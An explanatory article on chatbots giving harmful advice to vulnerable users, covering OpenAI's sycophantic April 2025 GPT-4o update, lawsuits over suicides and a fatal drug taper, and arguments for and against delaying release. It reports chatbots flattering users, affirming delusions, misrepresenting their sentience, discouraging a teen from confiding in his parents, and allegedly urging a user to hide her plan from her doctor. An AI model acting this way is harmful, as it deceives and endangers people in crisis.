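# Harmful chatbot advice to vulnerable users and whether to delay release

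## Chatbots, vulnerable users and what it means to withhold a product

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The most popular is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it had a billion weekly users by August 2026. Its best-known rivals are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People ask chatbots for recipes and help with code, but also about a lump, a debt, or whether life is worth living. Some users are children, and some are ill, alone or in crisis. Chatbots have sometimes agreed with vulnerable users' delusions or given them dangerous medical advice, and families have sued over deaths. Should a company withhold a chatbot until it has corrected these failures, or release it and correct them as they come to light?

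A vulnerable user is someone more likely to be harmed by bad advice because of age, mental illness, crisis, isolation or physical illness. Withholding means deciding not to offer a product, update or feature to some or all users until some condition is met. The alternative, release and repair, means offering a product with known or likely faults and correcting them using what the company learns from people's use of it.

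### How a company builds a chatbot and keeps changing it

A chatbot is built on a language model, a very large statistical system that generates text piece by piece. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes unusually plainly how the company makes one. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when this misleads or harms them.) Engineers start with a base model already trained on an enormous amount of text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies to a prompt, a set of scores rates each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores, or reward signals, cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves, and a company may discover which behaviour it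 has rewarded only by observing that model.

The company adds further layers around the model, and Anthropic describes several of them for Claude. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, including guidance on sensitive subjects. A classifier, a small second model, scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and triggers a banner with helplines when it detects them. A message like this, which points the user to a hotline, a professional or a trusted person, is called a crisis referral. Since 2025, ChatGPT has moved conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that OpenAI considers better at handling them, even if the user picked a different one, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's memory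 also lets it draw on past chats and files when it composes a reply, so two people who type the same question may get different answers.

The company can change any of these layers without renaming the product. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch, and users saw the same name throughout. With the August 2024 update, OpenAI admitted that it could not yet tell people exactly how the replies had changed. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting the system prompt. That August it changed GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat but kept another version, under the same name, in its tools for office work and programming. The free plan had three default models between May and October 2026, the last of which was GPT-6 Luna, listed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A finding about ChatGPT in March may therefore not hold in June,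 and the company has to decide every few weeks whether to release a change.

### General-purpose chatbots, companion apps and mental-health apps

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, which their makers sell for any task. A companion app, such as Character.AI or Replika, is a chatbot designed for an ongoing personal relationship with the user. Dedicated mental-health apps offer emotional support or something close to therapy.

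Users pay little attention to these boundaries. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of British adults in which two thirds of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health had used a general-purpose one. Legislators have trouble with the boundaries too. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* defines a companion chatbot as a system that responds in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs across repeated interactions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Built In, a technology news site, noted that ChatGPT can fit that description when people use it for personal conversation. According to The Jed Foundation's summary of its advice in *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, the American Psychological Association classes companion products as general-purpose chatbots.

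In the US, whether a chatbot needs medical clearance depends on what its maker claims it can do, as Wright (2025) explained to advisers of the Food and Drug Administration in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*. A chatbot needs the agency's clearance if its maker claims that it can diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder. In November 2025, Wright knew of no AI chatbot that had this clearance. A chatbot marketed only for wellness or entertainment does not need it, regardless of how people use the product.

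Apps built for mental health are not reliably safer. Between January and April 2026, the American children's-media charity Common Sense Media tested five of them in more than 3,100 exchanges, and Stanford psychiatrists read the transcripts. The charity's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that Wysa, which has six million users and accepts children from age 13, responded enthusiastically to a test persona's signs of psychosis and mania. Two apps that schools provide, Alongside and Sonar, did much better, and the testers credited their staff more than their models. When researchers simulated a crisis, a staff member phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. But Alongside's system rated one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as no risk.

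### Four kinds of harmful advice

Advice that encourages or assists self-harm is the gravest kind, and the subject of several lawsuits. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists the allegation that a chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old Texas boy with mild autism to hurt himself and told him that his parents were ruining his life.

A chatbot affirms a delusion when it agrees with, or builds on, a false belief that the user holds against the evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. Some of these users believed that they and the chatbot were discovering fantastical technologies, and the chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities to every user. Logs show what the chatbot wrote, but *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan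 and colleagues, 2026) relied on weaker evidence, 185 written reports from affected people or those close to them. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the belief. The raters agreed only moderately on which reports described a delusion. Because people had come forward specifically to report harm, and nobody could verify their stories, the figures don't show how common such episodes are or whether the chatbot caused them.

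Dangerous medical or dietary advice often looks sensible. Fasting, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but serious risk for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which gives this example, examines 15,555 real health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The study found unsafe doses, harmful self-diagnoses, missing warnings and failures to send people to a doctor. A separate AI model rated most replies safe and about one conversation in five high-risk, a rating that reflects danger rather than actual injuries. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though users may have asked the later models harder questions.

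When a chatbot fails to notice a crisis, each sentence of its reply may be harmless on its own. Peart and colleagues give the example of a student who wants help with coursework and mentions poor sleep, a lost appetite and missed classes at different points in a long conversation. A chatbot that only edits the essay has missed something that a good teacher would probably have caught. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child-safety practitioners likewise warned that a reply with no prohibited content can leave a young person worse off. They also disagreed about which replies to the same scenario were harmful, which makes it harder to set a fixed pass mark for release.

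### Who is vulnerable, and why the company seldom knows

Vulnerability depends heavily on circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in health care and finance to invent clients at three levels of vulnerability, based on low income, isolation, chronic illness and poor access to help. The most vulnerable clients had several of these problems. An AI judge then scored replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point scale. It gave the replies about 5 ("safe") when it had no information about the client, but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable one. Including up to five facts about the client in the question to the chatbot did not close the gap, even when the professionals had chosen the facts.

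Roy Chowdhury and Garimella saw a similar pattern among real users. About one in four conversations that looked safe in isolation was unsafe for the person asking, given what that person had told ChatGPT earlier. When that history was taken into account, fitness advice went from among the safest topics to among the riskiest. In most of the harmful cases, the warning was already in the user's history, but the chatbot may not have had access to it. The researchers had pooled each user's earlier conversations into one profile, whereas a chatbot without memory works only from the current conversation.

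OpenAI has tried to bridge part of this gap with "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious danger from one chat to the next for a limited time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). So far they cover self-harm and harm to others, and they can record only what the user reveals. People hold back even from doctors. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations in British general practice in which only four patients raised everything they had meant to. Some people do not know they are in trouble. According to Lazzaro's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025), Joe Braidwood, who founded the therapy app Yara AI, came to think that no clear line separates everyday stress from serious illness and that anyone can cross from one to the other at any time.

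Even a user's age is hard to establish. Anthropic asks users to affirm that they are at least 18, then uses classifiers to detect children who reveal their age. OpenAI estimates from behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals including the topics a person raises, the hours they use the product and the age of the account. OpenAI concedes that the method is imperfect, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version. An adult can correct the mistake with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI called such checks "a privacy compromise for adults" in an announcement covered by 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

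### What "delay" can mean

A call to delay a chatbot may refer to any of seven decisions, which differ most in what they leave people with. Some leave an older version in place. With others, people turn to a substitute, meaning whatever a person uses when a given chatbot is unavailable: another chatbot, a search engine, a friend, a clinician or nothing.

| Decision | What the company does | What people have meanwhile |
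|---|---|---|
| Postponing a launch | Keeps a new product off the market | A substitute |
| Holding back an update | Leaves the current version running | The current version, faults included |
| Holding back one feature | Offers the product without it | The rest of the product |
| Excluding a group | Refuses, for example, minors | The product for most, a substitute for the excluded |
| Staged access | Starts with a few users and adds more | The new version for some, the old one or a substitute for others |
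| Rollback | Replaces a released version with an earlier one | The earlier version |
| Permanent withdrawal | Ends the product | A substitute |

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users, who liked it. Its automated tests also looked good, but some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of those impressions, but decided to launch, and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. It later admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". Users had access to ChatGPT throughout, and would also have kept it if OpenAI had withheld the update.

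When a developer postpones a chatbot's launch, users have no earlier version to use in the meantime. Futurism reported that the Vitiligo Research Foundation, a charity for people with a skin condition, paused its forthcoming therapy bot after reading news stories about delusions among users of other chatbots. A company can also withhold the whole product from one group, as Anthropic does by disabling accounts that it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI withholds only some features from teenagers, who can use a version of ChatGPT with limits on romantic role-play and some other content.

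Staged access is not always a safety measure. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in October 2026, paying users got it a day before everyone else, and OpenAI gave no safety reason for the order. Safety may also be only one of the reasons for a permanent withdrawal. Braidwood and his co-founder, a clinical psychologist, closed Yara AI in November 2025 because they had come to think it dangerous for people in crisis. Braidwood told Lazzaro that nothing alarming had happened on the app, which had a few thousand users, and that the company had run out of money in July. Withdrawal can also leave users without support. Two of the apps that Common Sense Media was testing, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 without notice, explanation or referral to other care. Together they had reported more than three million users.

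### Three positions and four questions

Some people think a company should withhold a chatbot from everyone until it has fixed the failures that endanger vulnerable users. Others think the company should release it and fix faults as they appear. They argue that many faults show up only in use and that a withheld product helps nobody. A middle position would keep minors out or give them a restricted version, but let adults choose for themselves, or "treat adults like adults", as OpenAI puts it.

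Much of the disagreement is about whether tests can find the failures before release. If they can, withholding ends when the product passes and goes on sale. OpenAI concluded from the April 2025 episode that its evaluations "won't catch everything". Supporters of release can cite this as a reason to learn from real use, while supporters of delay can cite it as a reason to wait for better tests.

It also matters whether a company can fix known failures. If it cannot, withholding the product until it is repaired means withholding it permanently, and releasing it to repair later means promising a repair that nobody can make.

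Whether withholding a chatbot does more harm than good depends on what its users turn to instead. A teenager who loses a chatbot and talks to a parent is better off than one who turns to a worse chatbot or to no one.

In April 2025 OpenAI alone decided whether to release its product, based on test results that outsiders had not seen. Legislators, courts, medical regulators and parents all have some claim to a say in such decisions, and adults who value the product may think the choice is theirs.

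## Cases in which a chatbot's advice was followed by harm

Most public information about individual cases comes from lawsuits. A lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers describe what they believe happened and choose quotations that support it. Nobody verifies a complaint before it becomes public. A published transcript or an admission by the company is better evidence of what a chatbot wrote. A court's finding would be stronger evidence than either, but no court has yet decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths described here.

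### The first cases, 2023 and 2024

*Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), published by the Belgian newspaper La Libre, is an interview with the widow of a man in his thirties, a father of two. He had become intensely anxious about the environment, and The Brussels Times dates the first signs of trouble to about two years before his death. He began talking to Eliza, the default character on the companion app Chai. A Vice report in the AI Incident Database notes that the app's maker, Chai Research, did not market it for mental health. According to The Markup (2023), the man offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would take care of the planet. When he spoke of suicide, the chatbot replied that they would live together "as one person, in paradise". He died by suicide six weeks after the conversations began.

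His widow showed the logs to journalists at La Libre, TheBlaze reported, but the public has seen only extracts, and the English translations differ slightly. She is convinced that he would be alive if he had never talked to Eliza. Chai Research told La Libre that it was improving the chatbot and would "from now on" show a crisis referral to people with suicidal thoughts, which implies that it had not done so reliably before.

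In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, had published screenshots in which Tessa recommended counting calories and weighing oneself regularly, which is dangerous for many of the people Tessa was meant to help. Researchers had designed Tessa to give prewritten replies, but the company that ran it had since added generative AI. The charity admitted that the chatbot might have given harmful information. The evidence of what Tessa wrote is strong, but nobody has shown that its advice injured a user.

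Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleges that he became attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones* and withdrew from the people around him. In messages quoted in her complaint, the character asked him whether he had a plan to kill himself. In their last exchange, he suggested he could "come home" to it at once, and it urged him to. Garcia reads that reply as encouragement to die because of what her son had told the character earlier, though on its own it is a line of romantic role-play. In other messages, the character had told him not to hurt himself.

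Character.AI offered its condolences and added crisis referrals. It also said that Setzer had used an editing feature to make some of the character's replies sexually explicit, so even a genuine log can contain words that the chatbot did not produce. The company later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), and no jury weighed the evidence.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini abruptly told Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, that he was a burden on society and should die. He had been using it for coursework about older adults. Anyone could read the whole conversation through a public link. Google called the reply nonsensical and admitted that it broke the company's policies. Reddy was shaken but was not physically harmed.

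### Adam Raine and ChatGPT, 2025

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, at 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, written by Edelson PC, quotes his chats at length. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and empty, and that knowing he could end his life calmed him. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". By March 2025 he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning.

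The family's gravest allegations concern his last months, when they say ChatGPT gave him technical information about suicide methods and kept talking after he sent photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, although it sometimes suggested medical attention. After he described a difficult conversation with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. Later he wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that they would carry the weight for the rest of their lives but that he did not owe them his survival, and it offered to help him write them a letter. The complaint gives two dates for this exchange, five days before his death and the day before it.

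The lawyers also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The second number would include any messages urging him to call a suicide hotline, so it is less damning than it looks. Their figures on OpenAI's monitoring are more informative. They allege that its software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, and that OpenAI never ended a conversation in response. They say the same software scored the last image he sent, on the night he died, at zero risk.

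OpenAI filed its formal answer in November 2025. Its central claim, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), was that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. They added that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. He had also told ChatGPT that a higher dose of a medicine had worsened his depression, according to *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide*. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed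 to act".

The two sides disagree mainly about context. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats, but it did not call the quotations false. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. By December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

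Both accounts of the referrals may be true. A chatbot could point a boy towards help a hundred times over several months and still give him dangerous replies when he was most at risk. After the family sued, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, "eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards", as quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. The company was describing long conversations in general and did not concede that this problem explained the boy's death.

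### Lawsuits filed in 2026

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the suicide of his son Jonathan, 36, in October 2025. He alleges that Gemini convinced his son that it was a conscious being who loved him, and then encouraged him to die. Google responded that Gemini had told Jonathan Gavalas that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. This is the most serious case against Gemini, though the evidence is much weaker than Reddy's public transcript.

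A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California court on 11 June, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to the suicide of her daughter, who had confided in it on the night she died (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) describes the claim instead as a failure to do enough to prevent the death. Encouraging suicide and failing to prevent it are different faults, and a complaint may allege both.

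Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, who was 15, announced their suit in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the two groups representing the family, describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. They also say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. His father spoke of "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months", which is much lighter use than Raine's. This account comes entirely from the plaintiffs.

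EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports allegations by the parents of Bowen Wan, 31. Wan took lamotrigine, which prevents seizures. She worried that it affected her speech, and she had job interviews ahead because Amazon was eliminating her role. Her parents allege that on 16 January 2026 ChatGPT gave her a plan to reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days. They also allege that it advised her before a doctor's appointment on 29 January not to mention the plan, and that it praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on or about 12 February, roughly when the plan would have ended. According to the complaint, the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found that the level of the drug in her blood was far below the laboratory's normal range.

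The drug's American label calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, so the length of the alleged plan was not obviously wrong. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT helped Wan keep the plan from her doctor, who could have warned her or prescribed something else. An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version that was no longer available. OpenAI retired that model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after her estimated date of death.

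A Florida pastor alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, as Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. One of the resulting lawsuits alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

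The main cases differ in what supports each half of the claim, the chatbot's words and their effect.

| Case | Evidence of what the chatbot wrote | Evidence that it contributed to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, Chai | Logs read by a newspaper, extracts published | His widow's conviction |
| Tessa | Screenshots and the charity's admission | No known injury |
| Sewell Setzer, Character.AI | Extracts in a complaint; the company says he rewrote some replies | His mother's allegation, settled |
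| Vidhay Reddy, Gemini | Full public transcript and Google's admission | No known injury |
| Adam Raine, ChatGPT | Long extracts in a complaint, full transcripts given to the court | His parents' allegation, which OpenAI denies |
| Jonathan Gavalas, Gemini | Complaint only | His father's allegation; Google points to its referrals |
| Canadian woman, ChatGPT | Complaint only | Her mother's allegation |
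| Mathias Habib, ChatGPT | Complaint only | His family's allegation |
| Bowen Wan, ChatGPT | Complaint only | Her parents' allegation, with medical findings as they report them |

The best evidence of a chatbot's words comes from the two cases in which nobody is known to have been hurt.

### What the chatbot wrote and what it caused

A full transcript can usually establish what a chatbot wrote. It is harder to establish whether those words caused a death, because nobody can rerun the events to see if the person would have lived had the chatbot replied differently. Suicide usually has several causes, so the chatbot may have been one cause among others. A bad reply might be the deciding factor for someone already in danger, make a death happen sooner, or make no difference.

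The answer also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The Belgian widow compares Eliza with no chatbot. The Raines' lawyers mostly compare ChatGPT with a safer version that would have ended the conversation or insisted on outside help. The first comparison bears on whether to withhold a chatbot entirely, and the second on whether to withhold it until it is safer. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, so the update's rollback came too late for him and would not have addressed his earlier months of conversation with ChatGPT. If the complaint is right, the faults that mattered were in the version already released.

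In a memorandum filed in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) in the Superior Court of California, lawyers for seven plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT harms users in stages. They say its memory, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability make people psychologically dependent on it, and that it then takes the place of friends and family, reinforces the user's distorted thinking and fails to respond to signs of a crisis.

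Some of these links are easier to support than others. Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his parents' lawyers blame OpenAI's February change to its rules for conversations about self-harm. But a boy whose condition was worsening might have written more to ChatGPT under any rules, so his decline could just as easily have caused the increase.

The exchanges about his family are better evidence. Raine described a way someone might stop him, and ChatGPT argued against it. It could instead have told him to go to his parents that night. He might not have gone, and his parents might not have been able to prevent his death later, but ChatGPT discouraged one of the few things that could have helped.

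OpenAI's point that Raine was already at risk weakens the family's case on causation, because it is harder to be confident that someone who had been suicidal for years would have lived without the chatbot. His parents' own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But prior risk does not show that the chatbot was harmless, since it could still have endangered a user who was already vulnerable. Raine had also told ChatGPT much of this history, so the facts that OpenAI cites in its defence were in the conversations that its safeguards were meant to handle.

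This objection would not apply to the Habib case if his family's account is correct. However, "no history" may mean only that nobody knew of one. The Raines' lawyers concede that nobody would have known about ChatGPT's part in Adam's death if his family had not searched his devices, and a teenager can hide distress as well.

The argument from the terms of use mostly concerns responsibility. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that OpenAI listed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes of Raine's death. Breaking a rule may affect who is liable, but it does not change how a reply affected the person who read it. It is also hard to call such use unforeseeable, because OpenAI had written instructions for these conversations. The complaint quotes instructions from May 2024, under which ChatGPT was to provide "a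 space for users to feel heard and understood" when they discussed suicide.

Wan's case may be easier to decide because several of its causal links are physical. If the plan appears in the logs, a court can compare it with her prescriptions, the dates and the level of the drug in her blood. A medical expert can also estimate how much stopping a drug raises the risk of a fatal seizure, whereas no comparable measurement exists for the effect of telling a boy he owes nobody his survival. Doubts would remain, because she already wanted to stop the drug and might have done so alone, and sudden death in epilepsy also occurs in people who take their medicine.

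### What the cases share, and why they give no rate

Several of the deaths followed long and intensive use. The Belgian man talked to Eliza for six weeks, Setzer used Character.AI for about ten months, and Raine spent hours a day on ChatGPT. All three had reportedly withdrawn from other people. In the Raine and Gavalas cases, the companies point to repeated crisis referrals, while the families point to other things the chatbots wrote. If both are right, the referrals did not prevent the chatbots from giving dangerous replies in the same months. But the cases vary in length. Habib's father describes only a few conversations, and Wan's alleged plan lasted less than a month.

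Some of the resemblance among the cases comes from how lawyers assembled them. In February 2026 the California court grouped 12 suits against OpenAI under one judge, without deciding whether any allegation was true. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law had filed seven of them on a single day in November 2025, and Tech Justice Law had also helped prepare the Raine complaint. The groups' memorandum describes ChatGPT's harmful features in almost exactly the words of that complaint. Complaints that describe the same pattern in the same language are not independent evidence of it.

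The lawyers also had reason to choose similar cases, since courts are more likely to group suits that raise common questions. The first eight suits all concerned GPT-4o and alleged harm in or after April 2025. This could be because GPT-4o was unusually dangerous that spring, because the lawyers looked for people harmed by the same model at about the same time, or because most people were using that version.

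Features that these cases share, such as long use, did not necessarily cause the harm either. To learn whether long use is dangerous, a researcher would have to compare people who came to harm with similar people who used a chatbot just as much and did not. Lawsuits include only the first group. Long use could be common in these cases even if it did no harm, because lonely people may both spend more time with chatbots and be at greater risk of suicide, and because a long chat history gives lawyers more to quote.

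For the same reasons, the number of lawsuits does not measure how often chatbots harm people. A case reaches court only if someone finds the logs, suspects the chatbot and persuades a lawyer to take it on, so the count may miss many cases. The two groups wrote in the same memorandum that they were investigating "dozens" of other potential claimants, and each new announcement may prompt more families to look. The count may also include people who would have died anyway, since some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will die by suicide after talking to it, whatever it wrote to them. It also leaves out conversations that helped, such as those that persuaded someone to call a friend.

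## The case for withholding a chatbot until the failures are fixed

Nobody knows how often chatbots harm vulnerable users, and people who want chatbots withheld think companies should have found out before release. In *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and co-author Ramos argued that chatbots should never have reached the public "without extensive safety testing". Two months later, in *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Frances and two other psychiatrists asked legislators to require proof that new chatbots are both safe and effective.

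Some parents go further and ask for chatbots to be withdrawn or held back until they are shown to be safe. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, said in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), that OpenAI must guarantee ChatGPT's safety or pull GPT-4o "from the market today". At the same hearing, a mother testifying as Jane Doe, whose son had harmed himself while using Character.AI, asked for safety testing and "third-party certification" before release, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). IAPP reported that Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, said chatbot technology "in its current form" was not safe for children. Bereaved families later wrote to Congress to oppose "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support", according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).

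Former employees have joined them. Steven Adler led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, when the company banned erotic uses of its models because it had no safe way to manage them. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental-health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler wrote that if OpenAI believed it was ready, "it should prove it", in an essay DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. David Robinson, who quit OpenAI's safety team a year later, wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Robinson was worried about AI's wider dangers more than about advice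 to people in distress, but he objected to the same habit of releasing first and correcting later.

Their case combines four arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | A death or lasting injury is permanent. Someone who gets a chatbot late mostly loses a few months' use of it. A company should prefer the mistake it can correct. | The company should wait. |
| Consent | Releasing a chatbot to discover its faults is an experiment on its users. Experiments require informed consent. Children cannot give it, and people in crisis often cannot. | The company should look for the faults in some other way. |
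| Knowledge | The maker knows that the product will endanger some users. It could hold the product back. | By releasing it, the maker chooses to accept the harm. |
| Lock-in | Before release, nobody depends on the product. Afterwards, its users and revenue make withdrawal costly. | Anyone who wants to set conditions should set them before release. |

### Irreversible harm

Raine testified that on the day Adam died, Altman gave a public talk in which he recommended releasing AI systems and getting "feedback while the stakes are relatively low". "Low stakes for who?" Raine asked the senators. Altman may have meant low compared with the stakes of more powerful future AI, but that would not make a family's loss any smaller. Jane Doe said children have "minds and souls that cannot simply be reprogrammed once they are harmed".

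The argument for delay is weak where it assumes that people lose little by waiting. A student can wait a few months for a better essay editor. But if a chatbot would have talked someone out of suicide during those months, the release comes too late, and that death is as permanent as Adam Raine's. Even Frances, in *Warning*, calls chatbots "useful for the majority of users", meaning those with everyday problems or milder disorders, and dangerous for a minority with severe ones. Much of what the majority gains could wait, though some mild problems get worse without help. Supporters of delay have not compared the permanent harm caused by release with the permanent harm caused by waiting, which they would need to do to show that waiting is better.

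The case for withholding a chatbot is stronger when a delay does little harm. Few people would suffer lasting harm from waiting for chatbot erotica. If a company holds back an update, its users still have the current version.

### Consent

Frances and Ramos describe people who use chatbots for therapy as "experimental subjects who have not signed informed consent". Frances (2026) interviewed Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology in Stockholm, and the software engineer Stenqvist in *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*. They called it "unconscionable to treat the public like experimental guinea pigs".

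Altman's remark about feedback makes it more reasonable to compare releasing a chatbot to running an experiment. Every manufacturer learns from its customers, and nobody calls car buyers experimental subjects. But a car has to meet crash standards before it goes on sale, and its maker does not usually describe the sale as a way to find out whether it is safe.

Accepting the terms of use is a poor substitute for informed consent. Jane Doe testified that Character.AI tried to hold her son to a contract that he had supposedly accepted at 15 and that limited the company's liability to $100. Parents often can't consent for their children either, because they don't know that their children are using AI. At the same hearing, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media cited a poll in which only 37% of parents knew.

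The argument from consent gives no reason to refuse a chatbot to an adult who understands and accepts the risk. On its own, it supports warnings for adults and exclusion for children. To argue for withholding the product from everyone, supporters have to add that the company cannot tell which adults are in crisis, and that someone who accepted the risk while well may later fall ill. Willing adults would then have to wait to protect other people, which may be justified but needs a separate defence.

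### What the maker knew

Frances and Ramos write that the danger should have been apparent to the chatbots' creators "(and probably was)", which is a guess. There is better evidence that the risk of sycophancy was apparent. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 study in which Anthropic found that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written flattery over accurate answers. Adler says that a company can check for sycophancy with less than $10 of computing power, but OpenAI admitted that it had not tested its April 2025 update for it.

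Outsiders have also told companies about specific failures. In August 2025 researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and sent ChatGPT 1,200 prompts. They judged more than half of the replies dangerous, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. The researchers were looking for bad replies, so the share is weak evidence about ordinary use, but OpenAI could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem. It replied that its "work is ongoing" and gave no date for a fix. Torney testified that Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one in five test conversations with obvious references to suicide. After his charity shared its results, he said, only Meta's crisis communications staff got in touch.

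These examples support different charges. Meta and OpenAI kept products on sale after outsiders had reported failures. With the April 2025 update, OpenAI knew some testers had misgivings but hadn't measured the problem, so carelessness is the better accusation. If companies were to blame only for faults they knew about, they could avoid blame by not testing. Supporters therefore need the broader premise that the maker knew of the fault or could easily have discovered it.

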